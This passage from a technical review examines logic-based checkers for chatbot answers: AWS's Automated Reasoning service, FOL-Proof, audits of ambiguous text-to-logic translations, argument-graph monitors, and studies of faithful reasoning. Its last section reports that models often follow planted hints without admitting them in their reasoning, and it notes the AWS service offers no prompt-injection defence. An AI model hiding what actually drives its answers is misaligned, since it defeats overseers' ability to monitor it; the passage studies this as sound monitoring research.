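Disagreement doesn't prove that a sentence is ambiguous. A model may have made a mistake, or the policy may have two variables for the same thing, such as "tenure in months" and "months of service". In a study of one airline's policy, An and colleagues found that the variables typically needed revising when the service returned this verdict.

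Agreement also doesn't prove that a sentence is unambiguous, which is the more serious problem for a monitor. Agreement is still useful evidence. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English, formalize the English again, and treat a match between the two formulas as a sign that the translation is faithful. But HyperLogic's warning about shared misreadings applies here too, and when a sentence has two legitimate readings, several models may all choose the same one. Finding the other reading requires a method that lists the meanings a sentence allows.

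### High soundness from few approvals

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, which they built from an existing set of questions about 59 documents. The dataset has 377 correct answers and 186 that the service shouldn't approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each example three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and used rules that no expert had reviewed.

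The main measure was soundness, which they define as

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

Recall is the share of correct answers that a method approves. At the strictest setting, the service made 169 correct approvals and 10 wrong ones. Its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%, and its recall was 169/1,131 = 14.9%.

A checker can score high on soundness by rarely approving anything. It would score 100% if it rejected every answer, and 99.4%, the same as the service, if it approved only ten answers and all ten were wrong. The share of approvals that are correct is more useful to someone who has just received an approval. For the service, this was 169 out of 179, or 94.4%.

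| Method | Soundness | Recall | Approvals that were right | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translators agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 169 | 10 |
| Service, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% | 191 | 14 |
| Service, single translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 317 | 27 |
| Three model judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% | 366 | 30 |
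| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 622 | 49 |

Compared with using a single translation, requiring three translators to agree removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. It made an approval only about two percentage points more likely to be right.

The model judges come close to the service by this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost four times as many correct approvals, and 92.7% of its approvals were right, 1.7 points below the service. That gap could easily be chance, since the service made only ten wrong approvals. All the judges approved answers more readily than the service did, so the test doesn't show how they would compare at the same recall. The service has the advantage of giving a proof with each approval.

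In ordinary use, a larger share of a chatbot's answers may be correct. If 95% were correct, and each method's approval rates for correct and wrong answers stayed the same, about 99.4% of the answers the service approved would be correct, compared with 99.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The service would still withhold approval from about 85% of correct answers. An and colleagues consider this acceptable in regulated industries because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person.

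AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", a claim it made three months before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of the paper. AWS didn't define accuracy in the announcement. The figure resembles the soundness score, but a customer could reasonably take it to mean that the service recognises 99% of correct answers. On this benchmark, the service recognised 14.9% of them at the strictest setting, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

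### Revising rejected answers

The service's feedback can help a model improve an answer. When the verdict is "Satisfiable", the two scenarios show which condition the answer is missing. In the park example, the chatbot could answer that the visitor can get in if they buy 15 credits.

An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. The share of answers rated "Valid" rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Within five rounds, the model fixed 83.3% of the answers that started as "Invalid" and 68.8% of those that started as "Satisfiable", but only 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the "Impossible" ones. Fixing the last two kinds often requires changing the rules.

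The service itself judged the revised answers, so these figures don't show how many were correct. A test on ConditionalQA-logic gives some outside evidence. The service approved 23.6% of the answers after up to ten rounds of revision, and the reported scores imply that a panel of three model judges rejected about 43% of these. But the panel also rejected about two thirds of the correct answers in the main test, so many of its objections may have been mistaken. On 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable, the service approved only one revised answer. The panel approved nine when its own feedback guided the revisions, and three other methods approved all 14.

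Revision also takes time. In a guide for startups, AWS says the rewriting loop takes milliseconds, but An and colleagues report that each check takes 5–15 seconds on average.

### An airline policy with gaps

An and colleagues measured the effect of expert review by comparing two versions of the rules for Ryanair's refund policy on 62 test cases. The review took several hours. It raised the number of correct approvals from 11 to 20, out of a possible 44, and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The researchers held out only about a third of the cases, so the rest may have influenced the review.

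Some problems came from the policy's wording. It offers a possible refund if the scheduled departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether this applies to passengers who still took the flight. It is also unclear about deaths that occur on the day of travel instead of before it. An expert can choose an interpretation, but the solver then applies only that one. The record should identify who made the choice, because a passenger could reasonably dispute it.

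Other problems came from exceptions. The policy rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but lists exceptions in a later section. The automatic translation turned both parts into strict rules. When a passenger had been denied boarding, one rule excluded a refund and another granted it, so the service returned "Impossible". It correctly identified the two conflicting rules, and an expert could fix them by writing the exception into the first. A non-monotonic system could instead apply the general rule unless it found an exception, treating the exception much like an entry on Doyle's OUT list.

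### What a "Valid" verdict leaves out

A "Valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is fake, the service may return "Valid".

The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, and AWS advises customers to treat this as a warning. But AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* includes sample code that picks the worst of several verdicts and ranks "No translations" as better than "Valid". An application that copied this code would classify the homework answer as "Valid" unless it also checked for untranslated text.

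The service works only in English and doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input. It may also fail on policies with contradictory statements or complex arithmetic. AWS acknowledges that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and isn't suitable for decisions that need human judgement.

A check can also fail to run without anyone noticing. With two of the three main ways of calling the service, developers must mark the text they want checked. If they forget, the request still succeeds, and the only sign that no check took place is a zero in a usage field.

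The service only returns a verdict, and the customer's software determines what happens to the answer. A newer AWS product, Greenlight, can block AI agents' actions that violate company policies, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Who can recheck a verdict

A "Valid" finding contains the translated premises and conclusion, the rules that prove the conclusion, the policy version and any untranslated text. AWS recommends logging the findings with the original question and answer, any rewrites and the action taken. Customers have to build this log themselves.

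The verdict is nearly auditable. An outsider with the full record and the rules could repeat the proof on another solver, compare the translation with the original words, and use a report to trace each rule to numbered statements in the policy document.

In practice, outsiders depend on the customer for access. AWS's sample log entry gives each rule's identifier but not its text, so a passenger disputing a refund decision would need the airline to provide both the log and the rules. The sample also has no field for untranslated text, so a log that followed it exactly would omit the warning about the doctor's note. Researchers can't repeat the ConditionalQA-logic test because AWS hasn't released the altered dataset.

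### Policy-as-logic: a rival design

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) describes an IBM system that derives an answer from the policy instead of checking a chatbot's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy once into a logic program whose rules can depend on the absence of a fact. For each question, a smaller model extracts the relevant facts without seeing the policy, and a solver finds the program's stable models. This kind of logic can represent the airline's exceptions directly.

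The table shows accuracy in percent with GPT-OSS-120B. In the comparison method, the same model reads the whole policy and answers without a solver. The last two columns show accuracy on reworded versions of the questions.

| Task | Model alone | With the solver | Model alone, reworded | With the solver, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38 | 100 | 27 | 98 |
| Income tax | 7 | 31 | 0 | 29 |
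| Basketball transactions | 25 | 48 | 22 | 46 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 | 96 | 94 | 93 |

The solver helped most with baggage fees, which require exact arithmetic. It made little difference on workplace conduct, where the rules are simple and the hard part is judging whether a message describes a violation.

On income tax, all four models that the researchers tried as fact extractors scored 31% with the solver, and their scores also matched at every difficulty level. This suggests that most of the errors came from the translated rules, which all four shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translated policies. Reviewing the rules, as AWS recommends, might have caught those gaps.

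Extraction also caused errors. The smallest model copied $29,314 of income as $29,114, which changed the calculated tax by $1,956. The system extracts facts only once per question, so it has no second translation that might reveal such a mistake.

It can, however, reveal when the rules allow more than one answer. The solver found two or three stable models for 94 of the 300 baggage questions, because the policy doesn't specify which of a passenger's bags is free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the lowest fee. A monitor should report every possible fee instead, since the airline might apply the allowance differently.

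## Ambiguous sentences: FOL-Proof and the audits of text-to-logic translation

The park's phrase "final expense" had two meanings, and the verdict depended on which one the translator had stored. The museum notice has the same problem, because "closed on Monday" could mean every Monday or just one, such as a public holiday.

If the notice refers to every Monday, it contradicts M, the claim that the museum opens on Mondays. If it refers to one Monday, M can still be true as a description of the normal hours. A checker that always stores the first meaning will report a false conflict when the notice is about a holiday. One that always stores the second will miss a real conflict when the museum has changed its hours. It may also fail to detect that the holiday falls on the day of the visit, which would make W, the claim that a Monday visit is possible, false even though M is still true.

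### How a sentence can mislead a contradiction check

The table gives six common problems. Vagueness and hedging aren't ambiguity in the strict sense, but they cause similar trouble.

| Problem | Sentence | Compared with | When the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier scope | Every student read a book | No two students read the same book | Only if one book is meant for all the students |
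| Attachment | A student saw a teacher with a telescope | No teacher had a telescope | Only if the teacher had the telescope |
| Reference | The gallery is next to the museum, and it is closed on Mondays | The museum opens on Mondays | Only if "it" is the museum |
| Vagueness | The museum is near the station | The museum is 2 km from the station | Only if 2 km is too far to count as near |
| Generic statement | The museum opens on Mondays | The museum was closed last Monday | Only if the first sentence allows no exceptions |
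| Hedging | The museum may be closed on Monday | The museum is open on Monday | Only if the translation drops "may" |

A wrong choice in translation can create a conflict or hide one. Dropping "may" creates a conflict, while dropping the whole remark loses a warning, as happened to the tax-law caveat that VeriCoT couldn't express. Vague words are especially hard to translate because they don't have a short list of readings. Many cut-offs for "near" are defensible, and if the translator leaves the word undefined, the solver will never find a conflict between "near" and a distance.

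Even a sentence with one clear meaning can have several correct formulas, because the translator also chooses the vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". One formula treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another uses a single property, "passed some exam", and a third mentions grades. If a program stores "Ana passed some exam" using the property and "Ana passed no exam" using the relation, the solver will find no contradiction unless someone has added a rule connecting the property to the relation.

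### What the audits found

Clark and Katz, who developed the translation checker FOL-Proof, cite human audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation. The figure comes from *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), an audit by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, the same group at the University of Udine. Two annotators reviewed English sentences and their formulas from FOLIO and from MALLS, a dataset that GPT-4 generated. The control was a third set, GGC, which contains instructor-checked answers to textbook logic exercises.

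| | FOLIO | MALLS | GGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong formula | 38.9% | 36% | 0% |
| More than one defensible formula | 16.4% | 48% | 8.4% |

A revised version of the paper reports error rates of 42.5% for FOLIO and 42% for MALLS. Brunello and colleagues expect further scrutiny to change the counts slightly, because there are no standard criteria for marking a sentence as ambiguous.

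The 48% figure comes from 100 sentences, all written by a language model and read without context. The annotators also counted differences that rarely trouble a reader, such as whether "some pets are not mammals" means at least one pet or at least two. A solver does treat those as different claims, but the figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary sentences would confuse people.

Other differences they recorded matter more. "Either monkeys or birds" can be read as allowing both or only one. "An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission", with some further conditions, can describe one way to qualify as non-profit or define the whole category. A similar choice between readings decided whether the parental leave answer in the AWS example was "Invalid" or only "Satisfiable".

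Many formulas were simply wrong. One MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing *if* it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The published formula reversed this, requiring every relaxing vacation to include both. In FOLIO, 73 of the 275 entries were stories of about six sentences each, and one bad formula made the whole story count as wrong. If each wrong story contained only one bad formula, about 82% of the individual sentences were translated correctly.

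These errors distort scores. When the researchers used corrected formulas, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rose from 50.9% to 72.7% on FOLIO and from 66.0% to 84.0% on MALLS. An earlier paper, *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025), gave models the vocabulary and asked only for the formula. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the published formula for about 80% of FOLIO sentences. If the 82% estimate holds for those sentences too, a perfect translator wouldn't have scored much higher.

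Brunello and colleagues also traced some of the errors in MALLS to its instructions for annotators. If a sentence had no word such as "every" or "some", the instructions allowed either quantifier. For example, they accepted "there is a turtle that has a shell and can swim" as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". A record containing that formula wouldn't conflict with a claim that some other turtle has no shell. The instructions also accepted a formula meaning "there is something that, if it is a turtle, has a shell and can swim". In standard logic, this is true if anything exists that isn't a turtle, so it would hardly ever conflict with anything.

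A model can translate a sentence into a correct formula without noticing that the sentence has a second meaning. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) tested whether models notice, using AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences. When GPT-4 tried to spell out the possible meanings, people judged 32% of its answers correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may do much better. But the newer translation scores don't show this, because a model can score well by choosing the same reading as the reference.

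Models can already help people decide which translations to review. In the revised audit, Gemma judged each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and could propose a replacement. A simulated reviewer who checked the doubtful cases first would reach 90% accuracy after reading 20% of the FOLIO entries or 5% of the MALLS entries. A reviewer who started from the original formulas and checked them in random order would have to read 76% of either dataset to reach the same accuracy.

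### How FOL-Proof lists readings

FOL-Proof gets its list of meanings from a grammar instead of a language model. It checks a formula in four steps:

1. A parser applies the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules, to find the possible structures of the sentence. Each way of attaching "with a telescope" gives a separate structure.
2. Each structure leaves the order of quantifiers such as "every" and "a" open, so a second program lists the permitted orders.
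3. A fixed set of rules converts each result into a formula, or marks it as unsupported.
4. A solver compares the model's formula with each of these. It searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false, and if none exists, the two are equivalent.

"Every student read a book" has two readings:

- Different books allowed: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))
- One book for everyone: ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

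A model that wrote either formula would pass. Suppose it instead wrote ∀x ∃y (Student(x) ∧ Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)), which looks similar but means that everything in the world is a student who read a book. The solver could refute this with a world containing one student, the book that student read, and a dog. Both correct readings are true in that world, but the model's formula is false.

A certificate stores the sentence, the grammatical analysis, the rules used and the matching formula. An outsider can rerun the comparison and see which reading the system accepted.

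### What the near-perfect scores cover

In their first test of detection, Clark and Katz made a single change to a correct formula, such as removing a negation or reversing who admires whom. They used two existing benchmarks, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, and a new one with longer sentences, LongFaithCheck. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct formulas accepted, then the percentage of altered ones rejected.

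| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Ask Qwen2.5-7B whether the formula fits | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Translate into English and back, compare formulas | 90.3 / 22.0 | 94.2 / 16.0 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Translate into English, compare with the sentence clause by clause | 53.0 / 86.3 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 59.1 / 68.4 |

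The scores were perfect partly because the correct ProofWriter formulas in this test were ones that FOL-Proof had already certified. On the benchmark's full set of 8,049 sentences with their published formulas, FOL-Proof accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. Clark and Katz also prepared rules for each benchmark's conventions, with help from a language model, and tried them out on benchmark cases.

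All these benchmarks use simple English. The default rules exclude most relative clauses, pronouns that refer back to earlier sentences, words such as "may" and "most", and much of the meaning of tenses. FOL-Proof can list readings for two of the six problems in the earlier table, quantifier scope and attachment. It handles some generic statements with a fixed convention and has no general method for the other three problems. It would probably abstain very often on ordinary chatbot prose.

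Clark and Katz then checked formulas that language models had written. FOL-Proof agreed with the reference in at least 99.7% of cases on each of four benchmarks, although they tested it only on the ProofWriter sentences that its rules supported. The translators were small models, with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. On LongFaithCheck, 1,288 of their 3,000 formulas were malformed and only 692 were right.

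The same small models served as the competing judges, and simply accepting every well-formed formula beat them on this benchmark. That check had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right formulas accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) of 77.9%, compared with 63.9% for the best method based on a language model. We can therefore infer little from these comparisons about how a leading model would do as translator or judge.

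### Readings that speakers wouldn't intend

A grammar can produce a reading that hardly anyone would have in mind. In the tests on model-written formulas, FOL-Proof accepted 52 that didn't match the reference. Five involved a real ambiguity in sentences like "A girl saw every boy", which could describe one girl or several. The other 47 were less defensible:

- In 42 cases, it accepted "not all As are B" as a reading of "As are not B".
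- In five cases, it accepted "no A is P" as a reading of "Some A is not P".

Either mistake could cause a monitor to make errors. If a model outputs "Museums are not free" and the stored formula means only that at least one museum isn't free, the monitor would miss the conflict with "The history museum is free". If "Some museum is not open" is stored as "No museum is open", the monitor would report a false conflict with "The art museum is open".

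Clark and Katz calculate that accuracy would be 100% if these cases counted as genuine ambiguity. Counting them that way would be fair if the goal were to list every reading the grammar allows. But a monitor has to check what the speaker meant, so it should treat a reading marked "Certified" as "grammatically possible" and show that reading in plain English.

The risk grows if the system helps the model correct its formula. When a model was only asked to try again on 500 rejected translations, 4.8% were certified within three attempts. Describing the problem raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the nearest permitted readings raised it to 62.6%. But the model can pass by copying one of those readings, and the reading nearest to a mistaken formula isn't necessarily the intended one.

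### The price of certifying every premise

Clark and Katz also used certification to decide which reasoning problems a program should answer. Under strict gating, the program answers only if the question and every premise have certified translations. The alternative in the table uses an uncertified translation when there is no certified one. The figures are percentages.

| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
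|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gating: questions answered | 25.5 | 70.2 | 56.7 |
| Strict gating: answers that were right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With uncertified translations: questions answered | 89.8 | 96.6 | 87.4 |
| With uncertified translations: answers that were right | 88.0 | 96.1 | 100 |

Strict gating prevented every wrong answer, but it left almost three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. On PrOntoQA, it also left nearly a third of the questions unanswered without improving accuracy. Coverage falls quickly because one uncertified premise blocks the whole problem. If each of 20 sentences had an independent 95% chance of certification, all 20 would pass only 36% of the time.

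A monitor can sometimes find a contradiction even when some claims lack a certificate. Deductive logic is monotonic, so if two certified claims conflict, adding more claims can't remove the conflict, assuming that the certified readings are the intended ones. But the monitor needs every claim to report that there is *no* contradiction, because any missing claim might conflict with the rest.

### Mistaken attacks and supports

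Argumentation systems can work without translating sentences into formulas, but they still require a judgment about which claims support or attack which. For example, whether N attacks M depends on what "Closed on Monday" means.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract these links. The model picks out the claims in a text, identifies the main conclusion and works backwards to the reasons for and against it. It can also supply unstated premises and recognise undercutting attacks, which target a step in the reasoning.

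Some of the system's choices make the graphs tidier but could mislead a monitor. The graphs can't contain loops, so the system can't record that M and N attack each other. If it recorded only N's attack on M, and nothing else attacked N, the grounded extension would include N instead of leaving both undecided.

An optional step removes any direct link between two claims that are also connected through a third. This is harmless in a diagram, but it can discard separate support for a claim. Suppose a ticket receipt supports the claim that a visit took place, both directly and through a claim about the time of entry. If the system deletes the direct link and someone then withdraws the time of entry, the visit loses its recorded support, although the receipt still supports it.

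Asking another model to review the graph introduces new mistakes. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted structural errors in 112 human-annotated graphs. Their reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found 96–100% of each kind of error in at least one of three attempts. But it flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. It sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. A conventional program found all the planted errors in about a millisecond per graph, with no false alarms.

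That program can detect a missing field or a link to a claim that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether "attack" is the right label for a link. Bąba and Chudziak point out that nothing checks these labels in argumentative language models either. They recommend running exact checks first and leaving only questions about meaning to language models and, where necessary, people.

### Four responses to ambiguity

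The table compares four ways to handle a sentence like "Closed on Monday".

| Response | What the checker does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | Translates the formula into English and back, then compares the two formulas | Both formulas can contain the same mistake or the same reading |
| Listing readings | Writes a formula for each meaning and checks them all | The number of combinations grows quickly |
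| Asking the user | Describes a case that separates the readings | The user may not know the answer |
| Storing readings as assumptions | Keeps every reading and reports which conclusions depend on which | Someone has to think of the readings first |

**Round-trip translation** doesn't require a list of readings or a reference formula. Amrollahi and colleagues tried it on 227 rules from Texas transport and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas initially matched for 45–66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a model identified the step that had probably gone wrong and tried to repair it, up to three times. These repairs raised the match rate to 78–86%. When Claude diagnosed GPT's errors, the rates were 91% and 95%.

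A match is only moderate evidence that the translation is right. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of the rules that passed still showed a serious change of meaning, compared with 28% of those that failed. (A small language model made these judgements by comparing the original rule with the English reconstruction, so they contain errors too.)

The solver compares the two formulas with each other, not with the original sentence. If the first translation omits a condition, the English version will probably omit it too, and so will the second formula. This probably explains why the round trip in Clark and Katz's test rejected so few altered formulas on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. An ambiguous sentence can pass in the same way. If the first formula means "every Monday", the English version will too, and the round trip won't reveal that the original could also mean a single Monday.

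**Listing readings** accounts for that possibility. A monitor could check the record under each combination of readings and report whether a conflict arises under all, some or none of them. Only a conflict under every combination would justify firmly reporting a contradiction. But each additional sentence with two readings doubles the number of combinations, and Clark and Katz note that one long sentence can have thousands of grammatical structures.

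The output also has to make sense to the reader. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) proposes that fact-checkers rewrite an ambiguous claim to state one interpretation that the evidence clearly supports. In the museum example, "The notice contradicts the assistant if it means every Monday" would be more useful than "contradiction possible".

Asking the user works best with a concrete case. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, do this for statements about how programs should behave. Their tool, Monty, tests candidate formulas against the program, then selects the most plausible formula that the program satisfies and the most plausible one that it doesn't. If the two differ, Monty finds a situation where they give different results and asks which outcome the user intended. In one example, two versions of a rule about adding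 an item to a list differ only when the item is empty.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, 91.6% of Monty's answers were right on one dataset and 85% on a second. When the same model was used without Monty, 75% and 64% of its answers were right. Part of this gain came from filtering the candidates before asking the user any questions. The "user" was a program that knew the correct formula, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably people would answer.

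Monty's user normally wrote the statement, but a traveller reading a museum's notice has no special knowledge of what the museum meant. The monitor's question would be more useful if it were about something the traveller can find out, such as whether the museum is open on a particular date.

### Storing each reading as an assumption

De Kleer's labels, which list the sets of assumptions that support each claim, offer a way to postpone the choice. The following is an illustration worked by hand, not a test result. Suppose someone proposes three readings of the notice:

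- **N1:** the museum is closed every Monday.
- **N2:** it is closed only on the Monday of the trip.
- **N3:** it is closed only on some other Monday.

M now means that the museum *normally* opens on Mondays. We therefore need another assumption, H, that normal hours apply on the Monday of the trip. W depends on M, A and H, so its label is {M, A, H}. The label of V, the claim that a visit is possible on this trip, contains two sets, {M, A, H} and {T, B}.

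The program records {M, N1}, {H, N2} and each pair of readings as nogoods. If the notice is accurate, the results for the claims are as follows.

| Meaning of the notice | M: normally opens on Mondays | W: Monday visit possible | V: some visit possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: every Monday | Rejected | No support | Supported |
| N2: only the Monday of the trip | Supported | No support | Supported |
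| N3: only another Monday | Supported | Supported | Supported |

V has support under all three readings, so the assistant can recommend a Tuesday visit without settling what the notice means. W has support only under N3. If the user prefers Monday, the monitor should check whether the museum is open on that date. If it is, only N3 remains and W has support. If it isn't, W has no support, and the choice between N1 and N2 doesn't affect the trip.

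The user can also add later information to the record without translating the notice again. If the user learns that the museum was open last Monday, N1 becomes a nogood by itself, while N2 and N3 remain possible. An outsider could see which reading each verdict depended on and compare that reading with the words of the notice.

The labels can become very long if many conclusions depend on many ambiguous sentences, as in the ten-day trip. An incomplete list of readings is more dangerous, because the record doesn't show that a reading is missing. Suppose the translator had proposed only N1 and N3. If the program then received the fact that the museum was open last Monday, it would rule out N1 and treat N3 as the only remaining meaning. The assistant would then confirm the Monday visit, even if the notice was about the day of the visit.

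## What the systems share, where they differ, and what their records leave out

The record of the notice misled the assistant because nobody had entered the reading that turned out to matter. The other systems also have gaps, in different places. In the table, "conversation verifier" means the system He and colleagues built for *Grounded Continuation*, and "cross-question repair" means the one Salla and colleagues tested on case files. The last column assumes the outsider has the full record.

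| System | What counts as a claim | Who supplies the links | What happens in a conflict | Keeps alternative support? | When it abstains | What an outsider can recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's system | Any node the problem solver creates | The problem solver | Drops one assumption, chosen arbitrarily | Yes | Never, but it can hold neither a claim nor its denial | The labels |
| De Kleer's system | Any node the problem solver creates | The problem solver | Keeps every consistent set of assumptions | Yes | Doesn't choose between sets | The labels |
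| Dung's grounded extension | An argument, whatever its content | Whoever lists the attacks | Accepts only arguments it can defend | Yes, as separate arguments | When neither side prevails | Every argument's status |
| Conversation verifier | A statement in the conversation | A language model | The attacked claim loses its standing | No | Never; a statement with no entry fails | The search along the links |
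| Tether | The result of a check | A language model | A failure or newer version upstream unsettles the result | No | When a result is unsettled | The search along the links |
| Argumentative language models | One yes-or-no statement | The model being checked | A formula weighs the two sides | Yes, each supporter adds strength | Only in a later version, for middling strengths | The arithmetic |
| BeliefBank and REFLEX | A yes-or-no answer | Databases (BeliefBank) or the model (REFLEX) | The solver makes the cheapest change | Yes, as separate rules | Never | The choice of repair |
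| Cross-question repair | An answer, as a formula | Nobody; it stores no links | Revises answers or drops the new one | No | After two failed repairs | Whether the formulas are consistent |
| VeriCoT | A step of written reasoning | A language model, by supplying premises | Rejects the new step | No | When a step is ungrounded or untranslatable | Whether each step follows |
| AWS's service | The conclusion of an answer | A translated policy that experts can review | Returns "Invalid" or "Impossible" | Yes, if the rules include it | When text is unclear, untranslatable or too long | The proof |
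| FOL-Proof | The formula for one sentence | Not applicable | Doesn't compare claims | Not applicable | When a sentence falls outside its rules | The match between formula and reading |

In the conversation verifier, adding evidence for a claim oddly makes the claim easier to invalidate. When a speaker offers further support, the engine adds it to the list of entries the claim depends on, and the claim passes only if every entry still stands. If the record lists M, A, T and B under V, withdrawing M makes V fail, even though the user could still visit on Tuesday.

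The engine also never restores a claim that someone has undermined. In the museum conversation, N would put M out of standing and R would then do the same to N, but M would stay out until someone asserted it again. Doyle's system and the grounded extension would both restore M.

### Every guarantee starts after the translation

VeriCoT's proofs cover only its formulas, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and could rest on a premise such as "the sky is purple".

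The same condition applies to newer designs. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes a program that uses Lean, a proof-checking language, to decide whether an AI agent's proposed use of a tool complies with a reviewed policy. The program's guarantees depend on the formal specification and the inputs it trusts. A request to use a tool is usually already in a structured format, so there should be less to translate during the check, but someone still has to make sure the policy is correct.

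The translation's error rate depends heavily on the text. On a benchmark of edited facts, GPT-4o recorded the removal of a premise in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps where He and colleagues expected one. They also wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers debug a fault. With the most helpful prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 63% of the turns exactly right. On the four turns where a claim's standing or the engineers' understanding of the problem shifted, that figure was only 30%. One scripted conversation gives a rough estimate at best, but correct labels matter most for monitoring on those four turns.

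### Missing links and false links

A missing link and a false one can have opposite effects, depending on what the program searches for.

| System | If a link is missing | If a link is false |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation verifier, Tether | A claim can stand after losing its support | A sound claim can fail or need another check |
| VeriCoT, AWS's service | A sound claim can go unapproved | An unsound claim can pass |
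| Doyle's system, de Kleer's system, AutoResearch | Either error can occur | Either error can occur |
| Dung's grounded extension | Both sides of a conflict can stand | A sound claim can fail, or a bad one can return |

The conversation verifier and Tether look for a failure in something a claim depends on as a reason to reject the claim. If the link to that failure is missing, they don't find it. VeriCoT and AWS's service look for a proof of the claim, so a missing premise or rule usually leads them to withhold approval, while a false one can let them prove a claim they shouldn't.

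Doyle's system, de Kleer's and AutoResearch distinguish requirements from alternatives, so they are exposed to both errors. A missing requirement can keep a claim in, and a missing alternative can put one out, as the records for W and V showed. Measuring which mistake the extracting model makes more often would help in choosing a system.

### The stated reasons may not be the real ones

Even a perfect translation captures only the reasons a model writes down. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if the question influences the answer through that reasoning, and unfaithful if the model bypasses it to reach the answer and the text merely looks plausible.

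Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites these figures and extends the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. These rates are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

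A monitor's results also depend on which text it reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither.

Suppose the user says that the museum probably opens on Mondays (M), and the assistant agrees because of that remark but cites the museum's website. The record will list the website as the support for M, so M will stay in even if the user retracts the remark.

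This isn't necessarily a mistake. If the website lists Monday hours, M has good support, whatever led the assistant to assert it. A monitor can check that support just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. The record is much less useful for predicting what the model will do next or finding out whether it has a hidden aim, because both require knowing what actually causes its behaviour.

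Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written steps constrain its answer. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, in percent.

| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the planted error |
|---|---|---|
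| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Exam questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Harder reasoning problems (BBH) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

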